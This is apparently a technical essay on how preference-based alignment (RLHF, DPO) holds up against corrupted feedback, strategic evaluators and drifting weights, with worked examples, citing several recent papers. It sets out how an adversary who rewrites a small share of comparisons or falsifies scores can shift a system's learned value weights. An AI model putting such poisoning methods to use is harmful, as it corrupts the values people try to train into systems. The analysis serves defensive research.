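- Bounded bias means that each source of feedback may depart from the ideal answer probabilities, but only by a limited amount.
- Strategic misreporting means that evaluators may give any answers they like, but only in order to move the result towards what they want.

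### When 5% of the answers are false

Suppose the evaluator with weights (3, 1) answers questions in which one reply is a full point better on harm avoided. Without interference, 95.3% of the answers favour the safer reply. An adversary then replaces 5% of the answers without seeing them. If every replacement favours the riskier reply, the share falls to 0.95 × 95.3% = 90.5%, and the fitted weight settles at about 2.25. If every replacement favours the safer reply, the share rises to 95.5% and the weight settles at about 3.05. By mixing the two, the adversary can put the weight anywhere in between.

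More data does not narrow this range, because the false answers increase along with the honest ones. If the number of false answers is fixed, their share shrinks as the data grows. Fifty false answers are 5% of 1,000 but only 0.05% of 100,000, and at 0.05% they can move the limit only between 2.99 and 3.00.

A better method would not solve the problem either. An honest evaluator with a weight of 2.25 also favours the safer reply 90.5% of the time, so the same answers could come from a weight of 2.25 without interference or a weight of 3 with it. Any method's estimate must be wrong by at least 0.37 in one of these cases.

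The damage can change which replies the system accepts. In the earlier example, the new reply was 0.3 better on harm avoided and 0.8 worse on autonomy. If the weight on autonomy stays at 1, the system accepts this reply only when the weight on harm avoided is above 2.67. Replacing 1.8% of the answers is enough to push that weight below 2.67, so the system rejects the reply.

An adversary who sees the answers before choosing which to alter can change the fitted weight much more. Only 4.7% of the honest answers favour the riskier reply, so an adversary who can alter 5% of all answers can reverse all of those answers. Every answer then favours the safer reply, and the fitted weight grows without limit. The adversary can instead lower the weight to about 2.23.

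### Influence and the breakdown point

An answer's influence is the rate at which the estimate changes as a tiny share of the data is replaced with that answer. In a Bradley–Terry fit, it equals the gradient of the answer's log-likelihood with respect to the weight, divided by the curvature of the loss. In the example, the curvature is 0.045. A choice of the riskier reply has a gradient of −0.953, so its influence is about −21. A choice of the safer reply has an influence of only about 1, because the model already gives it a high probability. Replacing 1% of the answers with riskier choices therefore lowers the weight by about 0.2, while replacing 1% with safer choices raises it by about 0.01.

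An answer's pull on the weight also grows with the difference in scores between the two replies. An attacker who can falsify the recorded scores as well as the answers can bring the weight to zero by adding a single answer to 1,000 honest ones. In that answer, the evaluator appears to reject a reply about 900 points safer than the one chosen. Checking that all scores lie between 0 and 1 prevents this.

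Influence describes the effect of small amounts of corruption. The breakdown point is the smallest corrupted fraction that can make an estimate arbitrarily bad. If a system averages the weights of 100 evaluators, one evaluator can move the average as far as they like, so the breakdown point is 1%. The median breaks down only when about half the evaluators are corrupt. For the Bradley–Terry fit in the example, the breakdown point is 4.7% if the adversary sees the answers first. A more decisive evaluator's answers would be easier to corrupt in this way, because the adversary would have fewer contrary answers to reverse.

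Some robust methods make an answer's influence fall back towards zero as the answer becomes more extreme, which statisticians call the redescending property. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward, is not robust. Ordinary DPO minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The paper's replacement, Hölder-DPO, uses a family of divergences that includes the density power divergence, and has the redescending property.

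The density power divergence roughly multiplies each answer's influence by a power of the probability that the model gives it. With a power of one, an answer that goes against a lead of 3 keeps 4.7% of its usual influence, and one that goes against a lead of 10 keeps about 0.005%. This works best when honest people would almost never give the false answers. It cannot correct the 5% example, where honest evaluators choose the riskier reply quite often.

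### Guarantees for a corrupted fraction

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows the stronger kind of adversary, who inspects a stored set of comparisons and rewrites up to a fraction ε of them, including the answers and the scores.

The method first screens the scores for outliers. It then fits the weights by trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the weights and the fraction 1 − ε of the answers that fit each other best. Finding the exact optimum is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the answers most probable under the current weights and refitting the weights to those answers. Finally, it passes the fitted rewards to a robust planning method. When the data do not cover every direction in weight space, the method keeps a set of plausible weights and chooses a policy cautiously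 over that set.

Mandal and colleagues' guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviour. If they cover every direction in weight space, the bound on the value lost by the final policy is almost proportional to the corruption level ε. Under a weaker condition, which compares the data's coverage with what a target policy needs, the bound grows as ε^(1/4), so halving the bound requires a sixteenfold reduction in corruption. An additional condition on the target policy's average scores improves this rate to √ε. The analysis assumes enough comparisons for these terms to outweigh ordinary sampling error, so collecting more does not reduce them.

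The full bound for complete coverage also contains a factor of at least e^(2L), where L is an upper limit on the length of the vector of scores for a course of action. This factor is at least 7 for L = 1 and at least 22,000 for L = 5, so a guarantee proportional to ε can still be too weak to use.

Trimming introduces error when designers overestimate the corruption. If the adversary has lowered the share of safer choices to 90.5%, dropping the least probable 5% of answers restores the share to 95.3% and the weight to 3. But if all the answers are honest, the same trimming removes every riskier choice, and the weight rises to whatever limit the designers have set. Trimming 1% of honest answers gives a weight of 3.24, and trimming 0.1% gives 3.02. The error is proportional to ε when ε is small, as the theorem requires.

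### Robust direct preference optimisation

If the errors are random flips at a known rate ε, a learner can remove their effect exactly. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the loss ℓ for each answer with

[(1 − ε)·ℓ(answer) − ε·ℓ(reversed answer)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the original answers. With 10% of the answers flipped, the evaluator appears to choose the safer reply 86.2% of the time. The corrected loss converts this to (0.862 − 0.1)/0.8 = 95.3% and recovers the true weight of 3. Without correction, the estimated weight is 1.83. A common alternative, which adds the two loss terms instead of subtracting one, lowers it further to 1.32.

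For policies with a linear score, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε). Achieving the same bound as with clean data requires about 1.6 times as many answers when the flip rate ε is 10%, and 25 times as many when it is 40%. In their experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, the corrected version of DPO withstood added noise better than ordinary DPO.

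The correction requires the right flip rate, and the suggested way to choose it is cross-validation. If the true rate is 10% and the designers assume 15%, the corrected share is 101.7%, so no finite weight minimises the loss. An adversary can cause the same failure, because a correction meant for random errors can also magnify deliberate ones. When blind replacements have raised the share to 95.5%, correcting for a 5% flip rate gives 100.5%.

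Privacy protection creates a similar problem. Under local differential privacy, random noise is added to each answer before it leaves the evaluator, so the collector can't be certain what the original answer was. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, reduce both ordinary RLHF and DPO with linear scores to logistic regression, and show that corruption after the noise is harder to handle than corruption before it. Suppose the privacy step flips 25% of the answers at random, and the learner corrects for this by doubling the observed share's distance from 50%. An adversary who alters 5% of the answers after the flips can shift the corrected share by ten percentage points. Altering 5% before the flips would shift it by only five, because the flips would halve the change and the correction would double it back.

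### Several biased sources

Feedback often comes from several annotators or automated judges, each with a bias of its own. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a system that learns over K rounds. In each round, M sources compare the system's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the system's behaviour with probability p*ₖ in round k, but source m does so with probability pₖᵐ. For every source, the total deviation must satisfy

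Σₖ |pₖᵐ − p*ₖ| ≤ ω.

Regret here is the shortfall, summed over all rounds, in the probability that the ideal judge would prefer the system to the reference. If the system already knows how actions lead to outcomes, the algorithm's regret is at most of order d√(K/M) + dω, where d is the number of features in the reward. No algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than the larger of √(K/M) and ω. Both bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

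With 10,000 rounds, a budget of ω = 50 and four sources, both terms of the upper bound are 50, ignoring those factors and d. With 100 sources, the first term falls to 10 but the second stays at 50, so 25 times as many sources reduce the total only from 100 to 60. A budget of 50 is strict, since it allows an average bias of only half a percentage point. A constant bias of five percentage points would total 500 over the same period and keep adding to ω in every later round, so the bound would not guarantee that regret per round falls to zero.

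The proof that ω is unavoidable uses two actions. The ideal judge prefers one of them to the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2, but every source answers at random. These answers stay within the budget and contain no information about which action is better. The system therefore chooses wrongly half the time on average. Each wrong choice adds ω/K to its regret, so its expected regret is ω/2.

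Pooling the sources does not help in the worst case, because they may all have the same bias. Averaging M answers divides the variance of the noise by M but leaves a shared bias unchanged. If 100 sources all favour the safer reply 90.5% of the time instead of 95.3%, their pooled answers give a precise estimate of the wrong weight, 2.25.

Ignoring the bias can also magnify its effect. Shi and colleagues give a case in which a standard learner, which weights all answers equally and allows only for random noise, has regret of order ω√K. With ω = 10 and K = 10,000, that is 1,000, compared with 60 for √(K/M) + ω with M = 4 sources. The central step of this argument comes from earlier work on corrupted bandit problems. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons for which its estimates were very uncertain, because a biased answer can do the most harm there.

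If the system must also learn how actions lead to outcomes, the regret bound has an additional term of order √(H²D³K), where H is the number of steps in a task, D is the number of features that describe the environment, and K is the number of rounds. Adding more sources does not reduce this term. For H = 10 and D = 5, the term exceeds the largest possible regret, K, until about 12,500 rounds have passed. The designers must also set an upper limit on ω in advance, and the theorem does not apply if the true bias exceeds that limit.

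### Evaluators who exaggerate

Unlike a biased source, a strategic evaluator adapts their answers to how the system uses them. Suppose five evaluators all assign a weight of 1 to autonomy and weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively, to harm avoided. Each wants the system's weight on harm avoided as close as possible to their own. If the system fits a weight for each person and averages them, the result is 3. The evaluator with a weight of 5 can raise it to exactly 5 by answering as if their weight were 15, which in practice means never choosing the riskier reply.

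Pooling the answers before fitting changes which evaluators can gain by answering dishonestly. With honest answers, the pooled weight is 2.29. The evaluator who wants a weight of 5 can raise it only to 2.30, because they already choose the safer reply 99.3% of the time, but the evaluator who wants a weight of 1 can lower it to 1.16 by always choosing the riskier reply.

If the method takes the median of the fitted weights, no evaluator gains by lying. The median of the five weights is 3. The evaluators with weights of 4 and 5 cannot raise it by reporting more, and reporting less than 3 would move it further from what they want. The reverse holds for those with weights of 1 and 2. A method is strategyproof if answering honestly is always at least as good for each evaluator as answering any other way, whatever the others do.

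The argument for the median fails when evaluators care about the chosen option and there are several weights. Suppose three evaluators have weights (3, 1), (5, 3) and (2, 2), and the system takes the median on each consideration separately. The medians are (3, 2), which select climbing reply B. The first evaluator prefers A and can get it by reporting (5, 1), which changes the medians to (5, 2), even though the other two evaluators prefer B.

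Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that evaluators can manipulate existing methods of learning from several people by misreporting their preferences. In one example, one evaluator cares only about the first of two features and another cares only about the second. Option a scores (0.5, 0.5) and option b scores (0.75, 0). If both evaluators report honestly, the system selects a, which has the higher total. If the first evaluator claims to dislike the second feature, with weights (1, −1), the system selects b and that evaluator's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In another example, the same lie can also work when the system tries to help the worst-off evaluator instead.

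A single dishonest evaluator can destroy nearly all the value. Suppose every evaluator but one wants option a, the remaining one gains a tiny amount from option b, and b scores highly on a feature that nobody values. By claiming to care only about that feature, the dishonest evaluator can get b chosen, and the others lose everything they would have gained from a.

### What strategyproofness costs

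Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method (one in which evaluators cannot gain by lying) with k evaluators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the proof uses, a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must always follow the same voter. Suppose there are ten voters, and the one the rule follows values option a at 1 and option b at slightly less. The other nine value b at 1 and a at almost nothing. The rule picks a, for a total of about 1, when b would have given nearly 10.

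The paper avoids this result by restricting the problem. Its method estimates each evaluator's weights separately, with a margin of uncertainty, and takes the median weight for each consideration. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. The most an evaluator can gain by lying shrinks like √(d/n), where n is the number of answers per person. The remaining incentive to lie comes from estimation error.

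The theorem requires that the available policies can reach every combination of average scores within a box. The system can then raise its score on one consideration without lowering its score on another, so the best policy depends only on whether each weight is positive or negative. The climber's replies violate this assumption, because the ones that avoid more harm respect autonomy less. The guarantee therefore largely doesn't cover systems that have to trade considerations against each other.

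The claim that the policy approaches the best one as evaluators and answers both increase has another problem. The proof relies on the median of the evaluators' weights approaching their average as the number of evaluators grows, which is false for lopsided populations. Suppose 60% of people give a consideration a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 4. The average is 1, so total value is highest when the system raises this consideration as far as it can. But the median is −1, so the system lowers it, however many people it asks. The median ignores intensity whether it is exaggerated or real, so the stronger preference of the 40% has no extra effect.

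### Minorities that look like corruption

Other robust methods can also remove a minority's influence. Suppose the 5% example has no adversary, and 95% of the answers come from people with a weight of 3 on harm avoided. The other 5% come from people with a medical condition that makes the reply scored as safer more dangerous for them, so they always choose the other reply. The reply scored as safer again gets 90.5% of the answers. Trimming 5% of the answers returns the estimated weight to 3, the value it would have if these people had never answered.

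This would count as a success under the theorem of Mandal and colleagues, which treats the majority's weights as the truth and everything else as corruption. Shi and colleagues also measure every source against a single ideal judge and leave real differences in values to future work.

Whether to discount unusual answers depends on the target the designers chose. Discounting is correct if they want the weights of a typical user, but if they want to represent everyone, they should not call honest answers corrupt. Choosing a target does not help a designer who wants to include minorities and also expects attacks, because any method that uses only the answers must treat identical answers identically. If an honest 5% can move the weight from 3 to 2.25, a dishonest 5% can do the same.

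Designers can avoid this problem only with information from outside the pooled answers. If they know who gave each answer, they can compare it with that person's earlier answers instead of the majority's, so that a consistent minority no longer looks like noise. They can also send suspicious answers to a reviewer instead of deleting them. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* presents Hölder-DPO as a way to identify mislabelled comparisons, which could help select answers for review. But an attacker with many fake accounts can answer consistently too, so designers would also have to check that the accounts belong to real people.

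When each decision affects only the person who asked, separate weights for each group also avoid much of the conflict, because an attacker who invented a group would mostly corrupt that group's weights. This does not work for a shared decision, such as who receives a donor kidney, because one set of weights has to apply to everyone.

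## Bounded drift of the weights over time

A system that keeps learning while people use it never finishes fitting its weights, so its designers may want a limit on how far the weights can move. At least three different guarantees go by the name "bounded drift":

- A step cap limits how far the weights move in one update.
- A total cap limits how far the weights ever get from where they started.
- A tracking bound limits the distance between the weights and a target that may itself be moving.

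### Small steps add up

Capping the size of each update does not cap the total change in the weights. If the climber's assistant starts with weights (3, 1) and each update lowers the weight on harm avoided by 0.001, that weight falls from 3 to 2 after 1,000 updates. Replies A and B then tie, and the next such update makes the assistant switch from A to B.

A cap on how far the weights can move per step does not guarantee that they stay close to a moving target. If the target moves by 0.002 per step in a constant direction and the weights can move by only 0.001, the gap grows without limit. A cap on the weights' total drift does not guarantee it either, because the target can leave the permitted region. Conversely, keeping the weights close to the target does not limit their total drift, because they can end up anywhere the target goes.

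Limits on changes in behaviour also add up over successive updates. *MMLA* (2026) considers a system whose policy changes by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most κ per update. Each update can then change the probability of any set of outputs by at most √(κ/2). With κ = 0.0002, the limit is 0.01 for one update and 1 for 100 updates, which is no constraint because a probability can't change by more than 1. A single update with the same total divergence, 0.02, could change a probability by at most 0.1.

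In one case, smaller steps do reduce the total. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) removes from each update the part that would directly raise a measure of unsafe behaviour. The rest of the update can raise the measure only through the measure's curvature, by an amount proportional to the square of the step size. Taking ten times as many steps, each a tenth as long, therefore cuts the bound on the total increase to a tenth. This requires exact knowledge of which direction raises the measure. The bound also applies only to the measure, so the model's parameters can still move a long way.

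### Projection and reference points

Projection caps the total drift of the weights by returning them to the nearest point of an allowed set whenever they leave it. The weights stay in the set whatever feedback arrives, even if every answer is false.

Projection never takes the weights further from the target if the allowed set is convex and contains the target, but it keeps them from reaching a target outside the set. Suppose the designers allow weights from 2 to 4 on harm avoided and from 0.5 to 2 on autonomy. This set contains the evaluator's weights (3, 1) but excludes (1, 2), which the first example took to be the right weights. However much feedback it receives, the system can get no closer to (1, 2) than (2, 2), which selects reply B instead of C.

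Another method keeps the system away from the boundary. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps each step small enough that the margin on each constraint shrinks by at most half. A margin of 0.4 can fall to 0.2 and then to 0.1, but never reaches zero. The constraints in that paper apply to a policy's average results instead of its weights, and the proof depends on a reliable lower estimate of every margin.

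A penalty discourages movement of the weights without forbidding it. The system minimises the average fitting loss plus (λ/2)|w − w_ref|², where w_ref is a reference point, such as the designers' initial weights. Suppose the reference weight on harm avoided is 1, the evaluator's weight is 3, and the options in each question differ by one point on harm avoided. With unlimited honest answers, the fitted weight settles at 2.68 for λ = 0.01 and at 2.15 for λ = 0.05.

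In return, the penalty limits how far false answers can move the weight. With λ = 0.05, the weight settles at 2.51 if every answer favours the safer reply and at −1.81 if every answer favours the riskier one. Without the penalty, its magnitude would grow without limit in either case. The penalty is therefore useful only if the reference is close enough to the target for this protection to be worth the bias.

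RLHF usually applies such a penalty to the whole policy, by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the policy's divergence from a reference model. *ATLAS* (2026) splits the value lost into two parts. The first, "reference-induced bias", is the gap between the best policy and the best penalised policy. The second is the gap between the best penalised policy and the learned one. Better learning reduces only the second. Designers can reduce the first by updating the reference during training, but then the penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves in total.

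### The tracking bound

A tracking bound needs two assumptions. Each update must shrink the distance to the current target at least by a factor ρ, which is below 1, and the target must move by at most δ between updates. Write e_k for the distance after k updates. The next update reduces it to at most ρe_k, and the target's movement then adds at most δ:

e_(k+1) ≤ ρe_k + δ.

Applying this twice gives e₂ ≤ ρ²e₀ + ρδ + δ. After k updates,

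e_k ≤ ρ^k e₀ + δ(1 + ρ + … + ρ^(k−1)) ≤ ρ^k e₀ + δ/(1 − ρ).

The first term shrinks toward zero, but the second remains for as long as the target keeps moving. For gradient descent on the twenty comparisons, ρ was about 0.93. If the minimiser moved by 0.001 per step, the distance would eventually be at most about 0.014. For the same movement, the bound is 0.1 with ρ = 0.99 and 1 with ρ = 0.999. At ρ = 1 there is no bound, because the distance can grow by δ at every step.

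Other disturbances can take the place of δ. Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, prove the same formula for a system that random noise pushes around a fixed point. They fit it to data from a language model that repeatedly revised an abstract. Each round's change was about 40% of the previous one, until the changes levelled off at a small size. They note that a single series of shrinking changes does not show that different starting points lead to the same place. A direct test would start from several drafts and measure whether they become more alike, and designers could do the same with several starting weight vectors.

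*SAHOO* (2026) models drift in a system that repeatedly improves itself. In each cycle, the new drift is approximately L times the sum of the old drift and the improvement in quality, μ. If L < 1, the drift approaches Lμ/(1 − L). This limit is very sensitive to L. With μ = 0.01, it is 0.09 for L = 0.9 and 0.99 for L = 0.99. For L ≥ 1, the model predicts instability. Because the recursion is approximate, these limits are predictions, not guarantees.

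### Noise and lag

Suppose a person rates how much a consideration matters, and the system updates its weight after every rating:

w ← w + η(y − w).

The rating y equals the person's current weight plus an independent random error with variance σ² = 0.25, and the person's weight rises by δ = 0.001 per step.

Each update closes a fraction η of the average gap, and the target then reopens it by δ. These balance at a lag of δ/η. The noise has a balance of its own. An update multiplies the variance V of the learned weight by (1 − η)² and adds η²σ², so V settles where V = (1 − η)²V + η²σ², which gives V = ησ²/(2 − η). The mean squared error is therefore

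ησ²/(2 − η) + (δ/η)².

| Step size η | Noise | Squared lag | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1.0000 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.0013 | 0.0100 | 0.106 |
| 0.025 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 0.0132 | 0.0001 | 0.115 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives η³ = δ²(2 − η)²/σ², so the best step size is about 0.025. With that step size, the learned weight is on average 0.04 too low, which equals the person's weight 40 steps earlier. Even with the best step size for each drift rate, drift must be eight times slower to halve the error.

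Decreasing step sizes, which give convergence to a fixed target, fail when the target keeps drifting. With η = 1/t, the learned weight is the average of all ratings so far, and after 10,000 steps it lags behind the target by about 5.

Comparisons make tracking harder because each one gives less information than a rating. Suppose the person's weight on harm avoided is near 3 and drifts by 0.001 per answer, and the system learns from full-point comparisons. The curvature of the loss is then only about 0.045. If we treat the loss as quadratic near that point, the best step size is about 0.125 and the typical error is about 0.31, compared with 0.07 for ratings.

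### Which quantity the theorems bound

The same trade-off holds for many weights and for general losses. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, bound the expected squared distance between the weights and a moving minimiser. Their bound has one term for the starting error, one for noise and one for drift, and no step size makes both the noise and drift terms vanish. The bound requires the loss to have curvature of at least some μ > 0 in every direction, so it does not cover feedback with a null direction. Their formula for the best step size, (2Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3), where Δ is the drift per step, gives 0.02 in the rating example rather than 0.025, because their bound omits constant factors. They also show that when drift is small compared with noise, a system gets close to the target sooner if it starts with larger steps and reduces them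 towards this value.

*On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) also finds that the noise and drift terms are irreducible at a constant step size.

Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, bounds the sum of the expected squared distances over a whole run. In the rating example, the bound's noise and lag terms, averaged over a long run, are the two terms derived above. The analysis also allows errors that persist from one answer to the next, as they might if a person's mood affects a whole session. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step, the noise term triples and the step size that minimises Khodadadian's simplified bound falls from 0.02 to about 0.014.

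Khodadadian measures the target's movement by the sum of its squared steps, so a single jump of 1 counts as 1, while the same movement spread evenly over 1,000 steps counts as 0.001. At η = 0.025, his bound on the total squared error after the jump is 1,600, but the error calculated directly is about 20. The bound is much closer to the actual error when the target drifts steadily.

For some ranges of drift, he proves that no estimator can improve on the tuned step size by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even with access to all the later answers. But the constants in his upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 8,000, so the bounds establish how the error scales but not how large it is.

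Designers rarely know the drift and noise in advance, so Khodadadian runs several learners with different step sizes and combines their estimates according to their accuracy. This requires extra observations that equal the target on average. A second rating would meet this requirement, but a comparison would not, because it does not measure a weight directly.

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, prove a tracking bound of the form ρ^k e₀ + δ/(1 − ρ) for a different quantity. Their theorem concerns β, a coefficient in DPO that multiplies the policy's margin m. The margin is how much more the policy favours the chosen reply over the rejected one than the reference model does. As training increases the product βm, each comparison has less effect. The method therefore adjusts β to keep βm near a target z*:

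log β ← log β − η(βm − z*).

For a given m, the equilibrium is log(z*/m), which moves as training changes m. The theorem bounds the distance between log β and this equilibrium. It requires that 0 < ηz* < 2, that log β starts within some radius r of the equilibrium, and that the equilibrium moves by at most (1 − ρ)r per step.

With η = 0.1 and z* = 0.4, the contraction factor is 0.96 at the equilibrium and at most ρ = 0.97 while log β is within about 0.29 of it. If m changes by 0.1% per step, log β eventually stays within 0.001/(1 − 0.97) ≈ 0.033 of the equilibrium, so β stays within about 3.4% of its intended value.

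In the experiments, with z* = 0.4, tracking became much less steady at η = 5, where the condition first fails, and was unreliable at η = 8. Qu and colleagues say their analysis does not cover whether the policy converges. The policy could learn the wrong preferences even if β were perfectly controlled.

Other theorems bound the value of actions. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) bounds the distance between a system's estimates of long-run value and the true optimal values as rewards and environments change. A separate theorem bounds how far the optimal values move. This bound is the total change in rewards and environment multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, plus terms for acceleration and near-ties between actions. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,000, so the bound permits a large change in long-run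 values after a small change in rewards.

A bound on prediction error may not limit the weights much. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift*, study a classifier that combines text and images with weights α and 1 − α. They prove that its prediction error stays bounded if the data drift at a bounded rate. In another result, α moves towards 0 when the text remains less reliable than the images. This is desirable in a classifier, but a system with value weights could likewise keep its prediction error small while dropping a consideration altogether.

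*PREFER* (2026) learns how much each user cares about different aspects of a product and uses this to summarise reviews. Its theorem bounds regret on a substitute objective as preferences change, but the paper states that this does not establish how closely the estimates track the preferences. *PEARL* (2026) also bounds regret, assuming a limit on the total change in all users' preferences. Even for a user whose preferences never change, the bound grows with every interaction by twice the system's remaining calibration error. If that error is 0.05, this adds 100 to the bound over 1,000 interactions.

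### A claim that the steps vanish

Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes tests of AI systems in which the people affected help decide how much each measure counts. Surveys estimate the utility U that each group of stakeholders assigns to a measure such as accuracy or speed. The weights then change by

W ← Π(W + ηΔ), where Δ = λ_T G_T + λ_H G_H.

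Here Π is projection onto a closed, convex set, and G_T is a technical signal, such as one that discourages uneven results across measures. The human signal G_H is g(U) − w for each weight, where g turns utilities into weights.

Waggoner claims that the size of the steps goes to zero under "standard assumptions (Lipschitz gradients, compact constraint set)". A signal is Lipschitz if it changes at most in proportion to the change in the weights. A compact set of weights is bounded and includes its boundary. The paper gives no proof, and two examples show that these assumptions are not enough.

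In the first, one stakeholder's utility alternates between 0 and 1, the allowed weights run from 0 to 1, and the system uses only the human signal, with λ_H = 1 and g(U) = U. The update is then w ← w + η(U − w). With η = 0.1, the weight settles into a cycle between about 0.474 and 0.526:

0.9 × 0.526 ≈ 0.474 and 0.9 × 0.474 + 0.1 ≈ 0.526.

Every step has a length of about 0.053, for ever. The signal is Lipschitz in the weight and the allowed set is compact.

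The second example uses a signal that does not change over time, in case the claim was meant only for such signals. There are two weights, and the allowed set is a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). If (v₁, v₂) is the vector from the centre to the current weights, the update direction is (−v₂, v₁), which is always at right angles to it. This field is Lipschitz, and the weights stay positive.

With η = 0.1, each update multiplies the weights' distance from the centre by √1.01 before projection, so only weights that start exactly at the centre stay still. Weights that start halfway out reach the edge after about 140 updates. From then on, projection returns them to the edge after every update, and they move round it in steps of about 0.1, completing a circuit roughly every 63 updates.

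Waggoner's separate claim about convergence to fixed points also assumes that η is small and Δ is "monotone or pseudo-monotone". In its usual form, the monotonicity condition means that, to first order, the updates at two points never push those points further apart. The rotating field meets this condition, but the weights still end up circling the edge, however small η is.

The claim would be true if Δ were always the negative gradient of a fixed function f. If the gradient of f has Lipschitz constant M and η is below 2/M, each projected update lowers f by at least (1/η − M/2) times the squared length of the step. Since f has a minimum on a compact set, its total decrease is finite, so the squared step lengths have a finite sum and the steps shrink to zero. Waggoner may have had this case in mind, given the phrase "Lipschitz gradients", but f changes when the utilities change, and the framework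 does not ensure that the combined signal is a gradient with respect to the weights.

Another sufficient assumption is that the update is a contraction and its target converges. If only the human signal operates, the utilities stop changing, and ηλ_H lies between 0 and 1, then each update multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − ηλ_H, so the weights converge and the steps shrink to zero. Making η shrink to zero would also make the steps shrink to zero, because the signals are bounded on a compact set, but this alone would not guarantee that the weights converge. Steps of size 1/t have an infinite sum, so they could keep moving the weights around the disc forever.

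The paper also states that when stakeholders change their utilities, the next step has length at most η(λ_T L_T + λ_H L_H), where L_T and L_H are Lipschitz constants. Waggoner concludes that small shifts in preference cannot destabilise the benchmark. But the formula only limits the length of one step, and that limit does not depend on the size of the shift. The formula also uses the wrong constants, because a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a signal changes, not how large it is. For example, if U = 10, w = 0, η = 0.1 and λ_H = L_H = 1, the human signal alone moves the weight by 1, but the formula's human term allows only 0.1. A correct version would use upper bounds on the size of the signals.

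### Protecting good weights and preserving bad ones

A total cap keeps the weights near their starting values, whether those values are good or bad. Suppose again that (1, 2) are the right weights for the climber, and that the weights can never move more than 0.25 from where they start. An assistant that starts at (1, 2) will keep choosing reply C no matter how much bad feedback it gets, but one that starts at (3, 1) will keep choosing reply A no matter how much good feedback it gets.

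*MMLA* makes a related point about step caps, noting that "a small harmful change is still harmful". Any change in a policy makes things worse under some way of scoring outcomes, and better if those scores are reversed. So no learning rate above zero is safe by every standard, and a rate of zero prevents any improvement.

One reply is to limit how fast the weights move instead of how far. With a step cap of 0.001, moving from (3, 1) to (1, 2) takes at least 2,237 updates, which gives people time to notice a change and reverse it if it is bad. The cap also leaves people with bad weights for longer, and the protection fails if nobody is checking.

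Designers can also require stronger evidence for large changes. *SCI* (2025), a method for controlling the quality of a system's explanations, combines projection, a step cap and a limit on human corrections. It allows large updates only when the gap between the measured quality and its target persists. A similar rule for value weights would stop a brief burst of bad feedback from moving them far, but an attacker could still trigger large updates by keeping up the bad feedback for long enough.

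A third reply is to let the protection weaken as answers accumulate. The penalty in the earlier example applied to the average loss, so its bias never went away. The designers could instead add it once to the total loss. With λ = 1, the same reference weight of 1, and answers that match the evaluator's expected shares, the fitted weight is then about 2.15 after 20 answers, 2.68 after 100 and 2.96 after 1,000. This reduces the influence of a bad starting point over time, but it also lets continued false answers pull the fitted weight away from a good one.

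Finally, designers can base the allowed set on what they are confident about instead of on the current weights. They might forbid a negative weight on harm avoided and otherwise leave the weights free within wide limits. This excludes some clearly bad weights without keeping the weights near their starting values. But it relies on a judgement that did not come from the feedback, and if that judgement is wrong, projection will enforce the mistake until someone changes the set.

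## Feedback from people whom the system influences

The convergence theorems assume that the system does not affect people's answers, so the fitting loss has a fixed minimum. If the answers depend on the weights in use, each update can move that minimum. A tracking bound still holds if the minimum moves slowly enough, but the system's weights and people's weights can drift far together.

A recommender system influences people by choosing what they see, and a chatbot can persuade them. People can also get used to what they are repeatedly given. Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence of such effects in *Constructive Alignment*. In one experiment they cite, changing what 689,003 Facebook users saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised. People also tend to value an option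 more once they have chosen it, mostly when their preferences were initially weak or uncertain. These studies measured emotions, opinions and choices rather than value weights, but the feedback used to learn those weights consists of opinions and choices.

### The distribution map and stable points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. In its example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

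The theory's main object is the distribution map D, which assigns to each weight vector w the distribution of data D(w) that people produce when the system uses w. Retraining replaces w with the weights that fit these data best:

G(w) = the v that minimises the average of ℓ(z; v) over data z from D(w),

where ℓ is the loss. Weights are performatively stable if G(w) = w, so that a system that uses them and then retrains gets the same weights back.

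The map is ε-sensitive if, for any w and v,

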